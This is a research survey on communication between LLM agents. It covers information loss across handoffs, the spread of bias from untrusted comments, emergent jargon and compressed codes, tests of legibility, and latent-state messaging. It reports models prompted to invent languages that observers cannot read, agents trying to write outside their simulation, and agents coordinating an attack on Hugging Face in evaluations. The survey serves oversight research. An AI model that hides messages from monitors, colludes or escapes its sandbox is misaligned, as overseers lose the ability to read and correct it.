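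Content can also arrive intact and have no effect. In one of the tests by Huang and colleagues, five agents in a chain planned a patient's treatment. The second agent applied clinical guidelines and chose the right plan. The third, prompted to act as a biased senior clinician, proposed a wrong one. The last two agents checked the case and wrote the final plan. When their prompts described the third agent as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, although the prompts also included a warning that authorities may be mistaken. Without that description, the final plan was right in all ten. The guideline plan was the same in both cases, so a better message from the second agent might not have helped.

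### Measuring what survives

The most direct way to measure fidelity is to start from a known list of facts, have a reader answer questions from the final message alone, and count the right answers. The count depends partly on the reader, since a capable model may work out what a garbled message meant. It also usually gives every fact the same weight, so a brief that keeps 11 of 12 facts scores 92% even if the missing fact was the most important one, such as a warning about refunds.

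Checking whether the original names, numbers and phrases still appear in a message doesn't require a model. But this check penalizes harmless rewording and misses errors in how names and numbers are matched. For example, if a message swaps a project's owner and its reviewer, both names still appear. Zeng found both problems. When a strong model passed on the messages, one format scored 8.3 points lower on wording than on facts, because the model had rephrased facts without changing them. With a weak model, three formats scored 3 to 5 points higher on wording than on facts, which suggests that the message kept the names and numbers but matched them incorrectly.

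Similarity scores compare whole texts, and the simplest ones count shared words. Suppose the planner writes "Do not change the date function." The message "Change the date function" keeps four of those six words, while "Leave the date function alone" keeps three, so the faithful message scores lower than the one that reverses the instruction. Scores that compare numerical representations of meaning handle paraphrase better, but they still give each message a single score, and in a long brief a missing "not" may barely change it.

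A language model can also act as the judge. FActScore, for example, splits a text into separate claims and has a model check each one against a reference. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used it in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* to compare messages with their originals. This detects claims that an agent invented or altered, but not claims that it left out. The shop's brief would get a perfect score, because everything in it was true. To detect the missing warning, the judge would have to check whether the brief supports each claim in the planner's notes.

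### How losses add up

Suppose each handoff keeps a fact with probability 0.95, whatever happened to the other facts and at earlier handoffs. Then

chance that a fact survives n handoffs = 0.95ⁿ

A chain of agents can almost always lose information even when each agent looks reliable. If each agent has a 95% chance of passing on any given fact, independently of the other facts and handoffs, that fact has a 74% chance of surviving six handoffs. A message that began with 12 facts would keep about nine on average, and the chance that all 12 survive is only 2.5%.

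This analysis depends heavily on the assumption that losses are independent across facts and across agents. An agent that drops a heading may lose every fact under it at once. A fact that one agent copied easily may also be easy for the next agent, in which case most losses happen early and then stop.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, derive a rule that doesn't need facts to survive independently. It covers a chain in which each agent sees only the message before it. Let Y be the thing that the last agent has to get right, such as whether the shared function is safe to change, and let Mₖ be the message after handoff k, with M₀ as the original information. If the team's score is the logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for misplaced confidence, then

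total loss = Σ I(Y; Mₖ₋₁ | Mₖ)

Each term is the information about Y that was in one message and is missing from the next. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the code, the function is equally likely to be safe or unsafe to change, and the planner then finds out which. An ideal reader would be 90% sure of the answer from the planner's brief and 70% sure from the solver's summary. The remaining uncertainty is 0 bits for the planner, 0.47 bits after the first handoff and 0.88 bits after the second. The handoffs therefore lost 0.47 and 0.41 bits, which add up to the total loss of 0.88 bits.

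No term in the sum can be negative, so no agent can recover from a message what an earlier agent left out. A checker will not find the refund problem in the solver's summary, no matter how often it rereads it. Running the refund tests would bring in new evidence, which Ao and colleagues prove can raise the best achievable performance where rereading can't. In their experiments, a model correctly answered 24.3% of multiple-choice questions about fictional entities without a reference tool, about the same as guessing, and 82.7% with one. On general-knowledge questions, most of which it could already answer, the same model scored 87.2% with access to Wikipedia and 90.7% without.

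The theorem is about ideal readers, though. A real agent can overlook what a message implies, and a second agent with the same message may notice it, so a reviewer without new evidence can still be useful. To go beyond what the message contains, a reviewer needs its own access to the source or its own tests.

### Copying a brief through six handoffs

Zeng's July 2026 study measured these losses directly for different message formats. Each test began with a short brief that software had generated from 12 invented facts about a software migration, a technical incident or a delivery operation. The facts covered responsibilities, quantities, deadlines, dependencies and prohibitions. A model read the brief and rewrote it in full as a handoff message in an assigned format. A fresh call to the model then wrote the next handoff using only that message, and so on for six handoffs. After each handoff,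 a strong model answered 12 questions from the message, and software checked the answers against the original facts.

Two of the five formats were prose, one unrestricted and the other with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes exactly as they were. The third was JSON, a standard notation for labelled data, with six fixed fields for title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions. The fourth was a list of triples, each containing a subject, a relation and an object. The fifth was key-value lines, in which the model chose a label for each fact.

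The strong model was DeepSeek-v4-flash, and the weak one was a compressed Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table compares them on the same 50 briefs. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last is in percentage points.

| Format | Strong model: facts recalled after 6 handoffs | Weak model: wording kept after 1 | Weak model: wording kept after 6 | Weak model: fact recall lost from 1 to 6 |
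|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with precise instruction | 100.0 | 94.7 | 81.5 | 14.5 |
| Free prose | 99.8 | 87.3 | 70.7 | 21.8 |
| JSON | 99.7 | 84.2 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| Triples | 98.5 | 83.0 | 64.5 | 20.7 |
| Key-value lines | 97.7 | 72.5 | 59.3 | 14.2 |

Across all 100 briefs, the strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. Most of the loss came when it first converted the brief. Key-value lines lost 2.7 points at that step and almost nothing afterward. Only free prose kept declining, by 0.4 points between the first and sixth handoffs.

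With this model, a one-sentence instruction worked about as well as a fixed format and used fewer tokens. Messages averaged 143 tokens in precise prose and 194 in JSON. The model also used far more hidden reasoning to write JSON, so the total per handoff was about 282 tokens for prose and 768 for JSON. Because real agents do more than copy, Zeng also had each agent work out which item was most urgent before passing the brief on. The agents wrote 24% to 53% more, but fidelity changed by less than two points.

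After six handoffs, the weak model retained between 61% of the facts (in triples) and 82% (in precise prose). It had trouble writing JSON, and after one handoff it retained 80% of the facts in that format, compared with 96% in precise prose. But the JSON barely changed after that, so by the sixth handoff it still had 75% of the facts and had risen from fourth place to second, behind precise prose.

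The independence assumption can lead to a large underestimate of how many facts survive. If every handoff had lost the same share of the remaining facts as the first, JSON would have kept only 26% of the facts (0.80⁶), about a third of what it did keep. For precise prose, the same calculation gives 79%, close to the actual 82%.

Zeng attributes JSON's stability to its fixed fields, which keep each fact in the same place so the next agent can see where it belongs. The results for key-value lines, whose labels weren't fixed, support this. They lost about as much as JSON at the first handoff but three times as much afterwards. However, JSON was the only format with fixed fields, and the model had probably seen a lot of it in training, which might explain its stability just as well.

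A precise instruction seems better for a short chain or one made of strong models. In a long chain of weak models, JSON might overtake it at about the ninth or tenth handoff, according to Zeng, who extrapolated from six handoffs. A strong model could also write the JSON once and leave weak models to pass it on, although nobody has tested that combination. A simpler option is for the harness to attach the original brief to every message, so that ordinary software copies the text without loss and no model has to retype it. Each agent then has more tokens to read.

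### An error that survives as well as the truth

A format that preserves content also preserves errors. To test this, Zeng had the weak model pass on 40 briefs in each format. After the third handoff, Zeng replaced the task owner's name with a plausible one that appeared nowhere else in the brief. Each chain then continued for three more handoffs from the altered message and, separately, three from an unaltered copy. The replacement was possible in 164 of the 200 chains, because the model had already lost the correct name in the other 36.

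The agents passed on a false name about as reliably as a true one. In the altered messages, the false name was still present after the sixth handoff in 83% of chains using key-value lines, the lowest figure for any format, and in 100% of those using precise prose, with JSON at 97%. In the unaltered copies, the correct name survived in 86% to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

No agent could have corrected this error from the message, because the other facts didn't imply who the owner was. The result therefore doesn't show how agents would handle an error that contradicts something else in the brief. If the shop's planner had written that refunds use a different function but also listed the refund program among the function's users, an attentive solver might have noticed the contradiction.

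The false name did no detectable damage to the other 11 facts, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of up to 13 points in free prose. Few other facts depend on a name, whereas a wrong deadline might lead an agent to change the rest of a schedule to match it. Fixed fields make errors like these easier to check for, because software can compare the owner or deadline in each message with the original, but the format alone doesn't correct them.

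### Why other chains lose far more

Earlier experiments had suggested that chains of language models garble messages, as in the game of telephone. Mohamed and colleagues had models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one chain through Thai, the original news story was about a lorry driver fined because slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 after a rock came loose from it. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it.

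The most complicated chains used two to four other languages in each round and chose models at random. After ten rounds, or 30 to 50 translations, the original text supported only 5% to 8% of the claims in the final text. At a constant rate of loss, 57% to 70% of the claims would still have been supported after six translations, which is not far from the weak model's results in Zeng's relay study. The real figure was probably lower, because the scores had almost levelled off by the tenth round, so they must have fallen faster at first.

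All the models had between seven and nine billion parameters. The difficulty of the language also mattered. For one model, factual accuracy on news stories fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Chains that only rephrased English text also lost content, even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve the full meaning. A more restrictive prompt reduced the loss, as in Zeng's study, and so did lowering the temperature to make the output less random. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

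Ao and colleagues reported the steepest fall in accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly when it worked alone. Chains of two, three and five agents scored 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The reasoning model o4-mini fell from 89.9% alone to 37.0% in a chain of three.

These agents, however, passed on their own analysis instead of copying the question. In the three-agent chain, the prompt told the first agent to analyse what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge it involved, but not to answer it. The second agent received only that analysis and reasoned about the choices. The third received only the second agent's text and picked a letter. If the first agent's analysis didn't repeat the four options, the later agents had to choose between letters without knowing what they stood for. The scores fit this explanation,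 since almost three-quarters of the fall over five agents had already happened with two. That looks more like a large loss at one handoff than gradual loss across several.

In a further test on 50 of the questions, a three-agent chain scored 75.2% when the agents passed on a probability for each option and 58.1% when they passed on prose. Ao and colleagues attribute the difference to the format, but an agent that gives probabilities for the four options has in effect answered the question, which the prompt for the prose chain forbade. The test therefore shows that passing on a provisional answer helps, but not how much of the gain came from the numerical format. The simplest remedy would be to send the question along with the previous agent's message. For a longer source, such as the shop's code, the sender can say where the relevant file is and let the receiver open it.

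Instructions can also make chains look more faithful. An earlier study had 15 agents pass a rumour along in their own words, telling them to do so "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations with language models, repeated the experiment without that phrase, and the message's similarity to the original fell faster. A third version, which told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible, did not differ significantly from the one with no instruction about accuracy, but the comparison was too imprecise to show that the two were alike.

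The audit raises the concern that the original experiment measured obedience and presented it as natural social behaviour. For developers, the same result is good news because it means a few words in a prompt can improve fidelity. It also limits what the relay study can show. Zeng told every agent to pass on the complete handoff, so the 97.3% reflects only how well a strong model can copy a message when told to.

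| Experiment | Models | Task at each handoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng | Strong | Copy every fact | At least 97.3% of facts recalled after 6 handoffs |
| Zeng | 1.5 billion parameters | Copy every fact | 61% to 82% of facts recalled after 6 handoffs |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion parameters | Translate, several languages | 5% to 8% of claims supported after 30 to 50 translations |
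| Ao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | Analyse or reason, without the question | 22.5% of answers right after 5 agents, 90.7% for one |

The experiments use different measures, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the results are reasonably consistent. Weak models lose content even when they only have to copy it. Strong models copy almost perfectly, but they can lose most of what matters when their task is to turn a message into something else and they haven't been asked to keep the rest. Zeng interprets the evidence the same way.

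The shop's planner belongs in the second group. It had to turn its notes into a brief, and an instruction to copy accurately would not have told it which notes to include. Most handoffs between working agents are probably of this kind. The relay study provides little evidence about them, and none of these experiments checked strong models' ordinary working summaries against a list of facts.

### Influence that the words do not reveal

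An opinion can pass down a chain of agents without the evidence that shaped it. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, October 2026) tested this on the 2025 campaigns to recall elected officials in Taiwan. Three agents in turn judged whether an official should be recalled. Each gave a stance from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), a confidence level and a reason, and passed these on. Every agent also had the same official evidence, taken from Wikipedia and posts on the officials' Facebook pages.

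In the main test, only the first agent saw ten real social media comments, selected to lean towards recall. The researchers ran 32 cases through nine line-ups of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared each chain with an otherwise identical one without the comments.

| Agent | Shift towards recall |
|---|---|
| First, which saw the comments | +0.171 |
| Second | +0.105 |
| Third | +0.078 |

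The agents chose from seven positions spaced 0.33 apart. The first agent's average stance moved about half a step, from −0.18 to −0.01, which is almost neutral. More than half of this shift had disappeared by the third agent, but the rest was still statistically clear. Comments against recall produced a smaller shift in the opposite direction, which also carried down the chain.

The first agent rarely repeated the comments' claims. A GPT-4.1 judge, which had to support each finding with an exact quotation, found a claim from the comments in only 4.9% of the agent's reasons. The agents that gave the other 95.1% still moved by 0.147. Their reasons were more negative in tone than those from the chains without comments, but someone checking the messages for false or borrowed claims would have found almost nothing. No human checked the judge's findings, but the gap is large enough that a few missed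 claims would not change the conclusion.

The influence came mainly from the written reason. Hsu and colleagues repeated the test with different parts of the message removed and measured how far each later agent's stance was from the one it would have taken on the official evidence alone. The average distance was 0.097 with the full message, 0.067 with only the reason, and 0.021 with only the stance and confidence. A developer could therefore block most of the influence by passing on only numbers in fixed fields. But that would also block good reasons, and it would be useless in the shop, because a solver can't repair a program from a confidence score. Hsu and colleagues suggest marking which parts of a message have a source behind them, so that the receiver still gets the reasons and can discount the unsourced parts.

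The later agents could return to the official evidence. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the stance an agent received differed from the one it would have reached alone. The agent changed the stance in 42% of those cases, and on average it moved about a quarter of the way back to its own view. Agents were also less likely to repeat a stance they received from a different model (53%) than one from the same model (76%). The mix of models made no detectable difference to how much of the shift remained at the end of the chain, even though the lower repetition rate suggests using different models for successive checks.

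Access to a source helps agents only if the source is trustworthy. When every agent saw the ten comments, the later agents' shift was 0.032 larger than when only the first agent saw them. In Ao and colleagues' experiment, every agent should have received the question, but here it was safer to show the comments to only one agent and give the official evidence to all. The shift also depended on which agent read the untrusted material. In the first position, Claude shifted by 0.28, GPT by 0.17 and Gemini by 0.07, though Gemini's shift could have been due to chance. More extreme comments roughly doubled the shift, but showing 50 or 100 comments instead of ten did not increase it.

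Whether an official should be recalled has no agreed right answer, so the shift was not necessarily a mistake. But it depended on which comments the researchers had picked, and the third agent had no way of knowing that they had picked any. The usual measures of fidelity would not have detected this influence, because the second agent received exactly what the first one wrote. A developer can detect it with the same kind of control that replay uses, by running the first agent again without the untrusted material and comparing the two stances.

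## How agents come to use wording that people cannot follow

A message can reach the next agent with all its content and still mean little to a person who reads it. This can happen when the agents invent a word or use an ordinary word in a way that only their group understands.

### What favours short, private wording

Suppose the shop's team repairs date faults every day. Explaining the usual trap, that the function stops at the beginning of the end date and that refunds rely on this, takes about 20 tokens. If the planner calls it the "end trap", the first use takes 22 tokens, including the explanation, and each later use takes 2. Ten uses take 40 tokens instead of 200. The solver loses no information, but a person who opens the log at the tenth brief finds only "mind the end trap" and has to search for the explanation.

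Sometimes agents never explain a term because they shorten it gradually. "The end-date fault that breaks refunds" may become "the end-date fault" and then "end-date", with each version clear to an agent that remembers the one before. Agents can keep using the short form if they have a shared notes file or one long conversation. If every run started from an empty context, the planner would have to describe the fault in full each time.

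Training doesn't necessarily correct this, because a reward for task success alone does not favour ordinary meanings. Suppose the planner uses one of ten words to tell the solver which of ten files to open. Any one-to-one pairing of words and files works equally well if both agents know it, so 10! = 3,628,800 pairings earn the same reward, and perhaps only one follows ordinary usage. Language models start close to ordinary usage because they learned from human text, and a planner that changed a word on its own would lose reward by sending the solver to the wrong file. But the same is true of any pairing the agents share, so if both drift to a new one, the reward does not push them back to ordinary usage.

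A penalty on length gives agents an incentive to drift away from wording that people can follow. Suppose a successful repair earns 1, minus 0.001 for each token in the brief. Four attempts all succeed, three with briefs of 100 tokens and one with a brief of 20, so the rewards are 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.98. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this small difference gives the short brief an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone success among four attempts would get. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes a method that explicitly selects for brevity. Several agents invent compact symbol languages, and the method keeps the languages that produce right answers with fewer tokens, whether or not people can read them.

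Research on languages invented by agents is older than language-model agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, recalls a 2006 model in which simple agents met in pairs and proposed names until one name replaced the others, without anyone choosing it for the group. Later researchers trained neural networks to cooperate and let them develop their own signals. Templeton, in *An A.I. Just Developed Its Own New Language*, described agents from OpenAI and Berkeley whose language was systematic, roughly grammatical and partly non-verbal. In *Emergent linguistic phenomena in multi-agent communication games* (2019), communities of agents that came into contact either adopted the majority's language or, if they were evenly balanced, formed a simpler mixed one. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'naturally'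 In Multi-agent Dialog*, found that most of their agents' languages worked well for the task but that people could not interpret them.

### Conventions that nobody requested

Language-model agents adapt to each other without being told to. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) found in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* that two models' sentence structures grew more alike as a conversation went on. Quadir reports in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* that populations of agents can also settle on shared conventions through interaction alone. Baronchelli, who worked on that research, adds that a group can develop a bias that none of its members has. Testing one agent may therefore not reveal how a team will talk.

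The best-known examples come from Emergence AI, an American company that runs simulated towns of language-model agents. Its first experiment, which Desmarais (2026) described in May, had five towns of ten agents each and attracted attention mainly for theft and violence. A second report, in September, covered eight towns. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. In one town, according to Baronchelli, agents called independent reviewers "cold hands". Agents in another town said "the ledger remembers" to warn that others would hold an agent's past conduct against it. A phrase typically started with one agent and spread to others, and soon none of them explained it. Agents also used some phrases as patterns for new ones.

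Ordinary English words that have taken on a special meaning within a group can mislead a reader more easily than an invented code, because a reader can see that a made-up word needs explaining. Suppose the shop's solver and checker have come to use "clean" for a repair that passes the tests the solver suggested. The owner reads "the repair is clean," sees no need to look anything up, and concludes that refunds work.

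Press reports made the September result sound more sinister. Euronews ran the headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reported that up to half the messages in some towns were indecipherable during the 16-day experiment, and its headline presented the language as a way to shut people out. Half was the highest share, not a typical one for the eight towns. Baronchelli points out that nobody has shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. Emergence ran each town only once, so the experiment shows that such wording can arise but not how often it does.

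Downes (2026) reports in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* that the agents used less slang when a town included different models. This fits the recall experiment by Hsu and colleagues, in which agents were less likely to repeat a stance that came from a different model.

Baronchelli and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, followed new names through about 2.6 million messages in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in all three settings, but few became shared. Adoption was most common near the agent that coined the name, and in the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often. These findings are consistent with agents picking up names from messages they have seen and preferring shorter ones, but they don't prove that this is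 the cause.

Most names that spread across a town within hours were for tools and proposals, which seems harmless. But agents in one town also coined a burst of names after trying to write outside their simulation. A sudden rise in new names might therefore be a useful sign that a person should look more closely, though one burst in one town is weak evidence for using it as an alarm.

Controlled experiments can separately vary pressures that act together in the towns. Elias Stengel-Eskin, Simon Kirby and their collaborators built GlossoGen, an open-source platform released in September 2026, for this purpose. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes its main scenario, in which a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill. A stranger can observe the patient's symptoms but knows no Veyru medicine, while a doctor knows the medicine but must rely on the stranger's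 descriptions. The patient deteriorates if the two take too long to communicate, so long messages put the patient at risk. Repeated emergencies let the pair reuse any short forms they find.

Agents also developed their own wording under pressure in GlossoGen's spot-the-difference game. By default, GlossoGen doesn't let agents run code or contact anything outside the platform, which makes it easier to trace a convention to the conversation that produced it. One of the project's questions is how new agents learn a language that others developed. *Searching for Structure* (2024) partly answers this with simpler experiments. When language models passed artificial languages from one generation to the next, the languages became easier to learn, but their vocabularies could degrade.

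### Codes that models write on request

The clearest measurements come from experiments in which researchers asked for unusual wording or set limits that made ordinary wording difficult. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had one model describe one of ten pictures and another model pick it out. The pictures were flags, photographs or arrangements of geometric shapes. In the baseline test, the researchers asked for ordinary language but sometimes limited the length of the description. The table shows the results for a one-word limit.

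| Model | Flags: new words | Flags: right picture | Photos: new words | Photos: right picture | Shapes: new words | Shapes: right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 78% | 14% | 91% | 64% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 67% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 54% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 70% | 0% | 82% | 0% | 51% |
| Pixtral | 75% | 9% | 62% | 14% | 55% | 11% |

Nobody asked the models to invent words, but they had to keep to a word limit. When the limit was two words, invented words almost disappeared for every model except Pixtral. Some of the inventions are easy to follow, such as GPT-4o's "Surfdog" for a photograph, but others, such as "blorple" for a flag, are not.

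A strange word is not evidence that the receiver understood the message. Pixtral invented the most words for flags and photographs, but its receiver did about as well as someone guessing among ten pictures. Qwen2-VL invented none and did as well as GPT-4o on shapes. GPT-4o's invented words for flags did carry some information. Its receiver was right in 78% of the flag rounds, and 54% of the rounds used ordinary words. Even if the receiver got all of those right, it must also have been right in about half of the rounds with a new word.

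Carmeli and colleagues then told GPT-4o to invent a concise language for the pictures. With descriptions of about ten characters, its accuracy on flags was 89%, compared with 79% for ordinary language. A receiver that didn't know about the invented language scored 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on shapes.

In a third test, the researchers asked for secrecy by prompting the models to invent a language that an uninformed observer could not understand. Two copies of GPT-4o each invented a language without seeing the other's, yet they still succeeded 71% of the time on flags and 60% on photographs, about 30 percentage points better than the best pairs of different models. Copies of one model apparently invent similar codes. This is partly reassuring for monitoring, because another copy of the model might be able to read them too.

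Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*. They prompted models to rewrite documents for other models, with no need for a person to understand the result. The output, which they call BabelTele, mixes several languages with abbreviations, symbols and emojis. Zhu and colleagues describe this output as spontaneous, but their prompts encouraged all of these features. The prompts did not supply a codebook, so the reading model had to infer the meaning.

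At its best, BabelTele cut a text to 27.9% of its length while keeping 99.5% of its meaning by the paper's measure. The result was far from normal prose, judging by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Eight models had perplexities of 7 to 15 on the original texts and 109 to 301 on BabelTele. University students answered fewer questions correctly from BabelTele than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate, but that comparison used only ten texts with three questions each.

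BabelTele is not a private code either. In a larger test with 214 questions, models read encodings that other models wrote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the readers.

| Reader | Original text | Written by DeepSeek | by Gemini | by GPT-5.4 | by Claude | by Qwen | by Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 69.6 |
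| Gemini | 97.2 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 75.7 | 70.6 |

DeepSeek did almost 12 points better with GPT-5.4's encodings than with its own, which is evidence against each model having a code of its own. Which model wrote an encoding mattered more than whether the same model read it, perhaps partly because some models compressed the text much more. On another set of documents, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text and Gemini more than 95%. Strong compression also tended to make the reader write more reasoning before it answered, which used up some of the tokens saved.

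Even GPT-5.4 reading its own encoding lost about two points, and most other combinations lost more. A handoff in BabelTele can therefore be unreadable to people and also reduce the agents' accuracy.

### Whether people can still monitor the agents

Schmidt Sciences warns that if agents' messages became opaque, people could no longer read them to detect collusion or cheating, reconstruct how a team reached its answer, or step in and do one agent's job. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more worried that such communication could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own (*Import AI 472*; Clark, 2026). In one real incident, agents in OpenAI evaluations used shared shorthand while coordinating an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, although Baronchelli notes that the shorthand helped them organise and did not cause the attack.

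Other researchers think human language is a poor fit for agents. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) call it ambiguous and redundant, and argue that messages between agents should above all convey states and intentions reliably. They accept that plain language helps people supervise agents. Its redundancy is useful for supervision because a person who sees the same warning in two forms can notice when the two don't match.

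On the less alarming view, most of this wording is jargon that anyone can read after learning the context. Baronchelli expects agents that interact repeatedly and remember earlier exchanges to form shared expressions, as people do, and adds that conventions can help agents check each other's work. One sentence that Downes quotes from an Anthropic agent supports this view: "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time." It sounds like nonsense to a reader who doesn't know that "cold hands" are independent reviewers, but with that context it evidently describes a paper that improved through three reviews.

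A Belgian experiment supports the same point about words that agents invented from scratch. Its agents developed vocabularies for 37 data sets, including measurements of wine and of planets outside the solar system. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in the Chinese news report *AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系*, explains that people can analyse these words because each is tied to a concept, which is connected to the underlying sensor data. That connection is part of how those agents work, but a phrase like "cold hands" comes with no such record, so people have to infer its meaning from how agents use it.

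The evidence so far favours the jargon view for wording that arose unprompted. The published phrases from the towns are English, and several make sense once someone explains them. The most opaque texts, BabelTele and the covert picture languages, came from models that were asked or allowed to be opaque. Even so, jargon can defeat a monitor in practice, because a person who has to approve an agent's action within seconds has no time to work out a message that would become clear after a week with the logs. The town experiments also provide little evidence about teams that developers train for months with a penalty on length, where the pressure towards short wording would be much stronger.

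### Testing whether a message is legible

Asking an outside reader to predict what the receiver will do is a better test of a message than asking people whether it looks clear, because the owner who misread "clean" would have said that it did.

Suppose the shop's solver can respond to a brief in four ways. An engineer who knows the task but hasn't seen the brief predicts the response correctly 40% of the time, and so does a fresh copy of the solver's model. With the brief, the copy is right 85% of the time and the engineer 45%. For each reader,

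gain from the message = accuracy with the message − accuracy without it

The copy gains 45 points and the engineer only 5, so the brief contains information that guides the solver but that the engineer can't read. If the engineer's accuracy rises to 80% after a day with the team's old logs, the wording is jargon that people can learn. If it stays near 45%, the jargon view is wrong about this team. If neither reader gains anything, the message may have no effect on the solver. That could be true of some of the stranger lines from the towns, such as a Google agent's remark, also quoted by Downes, that "True kintsugi begins with accountability, not poetry". Kintsugi is the Japanese craft of mending pottery with visible seams, but a reader who knows this still can't tell what anyone is supposed to do.

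Carmeli and colleagues used a simple version of this test. Their "overseer" is a model that sees the same pictures as the receiver and tries to pick the right one, but treats the description as ordinary language. Its score measures how legible a message is at first sight. A real monitor would do better if it suspected a special language and had examples to learn from, so a low score doesn't show that the code can't be learned.

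The test works only if different readings of a message lead to different actions. When the checker writes "the repair is clean", the harness runs the final tests whichever meaning the checker intended, so an owner who misunderstands "clean" will still correctly predict that the tests run. To expose the misunderstanding, a developer would need to find a case where the solver suggested no refund tests and ask the owner whether the checker had run any.

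A developer can also test a plain translation of the private wording by putting it in place of the original message, replaying the run from that point, and comparing the results with replays that keep the original. If the receiver acts the same way on average, the translation has captured what affected its action at that step. The test also works for translations written by a language model, which people would otherwise have to trust because they can't read the original. A translation could still leave out something that affects only later steps, so the replays have to continue to the end of the run.

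A glossary made this way may not help with another team. In follow-up experiments by Baronchelli and colleagues, agents made up labels for objects with no distinguishing features, and separate populations settled on different labels. A developer who runs many teams would have to repeat the test for each team, and again as its wording changes.

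## Passing internal states instead of text

Even when agents write in a strange shorthand, a person can save the text, search it and learn what it means. Agents can also pass each other the numbers that a language model computes as it runs, instead of text. Researchers call this latent communication.

### Hidden states and key-value caches

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the list based on the earlier tokens. A hidden state is one layer's output for one token. The last layer's hidden state for the newest token determines how likely each possible next token is.

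Layers draw on earlier tokens through attention. For every token, each layer computes a key, which determines how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information later tokens can take from it. When the shop's planner writes the next word of its brief, each layer compares the current position with the keys in the planner's context and takes most from the values whose keys match best. The model saves the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

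A cache therefore covers the agent's whole context in a form that the model can use immediately, but it is large. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, each token adds 36 keys and 36 values of 1,024 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that is about 147 kilobytes for a token that is only a few bytes as text.

### What words leave out

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 latent communication methods, compares a token, which carries at most 15 to 17 bits, with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which has room for more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the information lost by sending text, because what a hidden state holds may not all be useful, and a brief of 100 tokens can carry up to 1,700 bits.

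Still, an agent writing text has to choose one word at a time, and the text doesn't show how likely it considered the alternatives. Suppose the planner has written "If this function changes, refunds will" and gives "break" a probability of 55% and "work" 45%. It writes "break", and the solver sees a prediction with no sign of doubt. The planner could add that it is unsure, but often it won't. The hidden state contains both options and their probabilities. An early method called CIPHER preserves them by sending a weighted average of the word embeddings, in this case 55% "break" and 45% "work".

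Communicating in text also takes time because the sender has to run the whole model once for each token it writes, and the receiver then has to compute its own keys and values for those tokens.

In the shop example, the planner's cache would give the solver the dozen files and the planner's notes, including the refund problem. The harness could also do this by copying all that text into the solver's context. If the planner and solver are the same model and the cache was computed only from text, the solver could recompute it from that text, so passing the cache just saves time.

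### The main designs

If the receiver is a copy of the sender's model, it can use the sender's key-value cache directly. The harness puts the sender's keys and values before the receiver's own at every layer, so the receiver attends to both, much as if it had read the sender's context itself. The harness can also insert a hidden state in place of a token's embedding or at a later layer. A different model computes keys and values differently, so the sender's must first be converted.

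| Design | What the sender passes | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | The cache from every layer | Copies of one model and access to their internal states |
| KVComm | The cache from selected layers | The same, plus sample tasks for selecting the layers |
| Interlat | Hidden states | Access to both models' internal states and a similar architecture |
| Cache-to-cache (C2C) | A converted cache | Access to both models' internal states and a converter trained for the pair |
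| Mixed designs, such as HyLaT | Text and internal states | The access that the internal states require |

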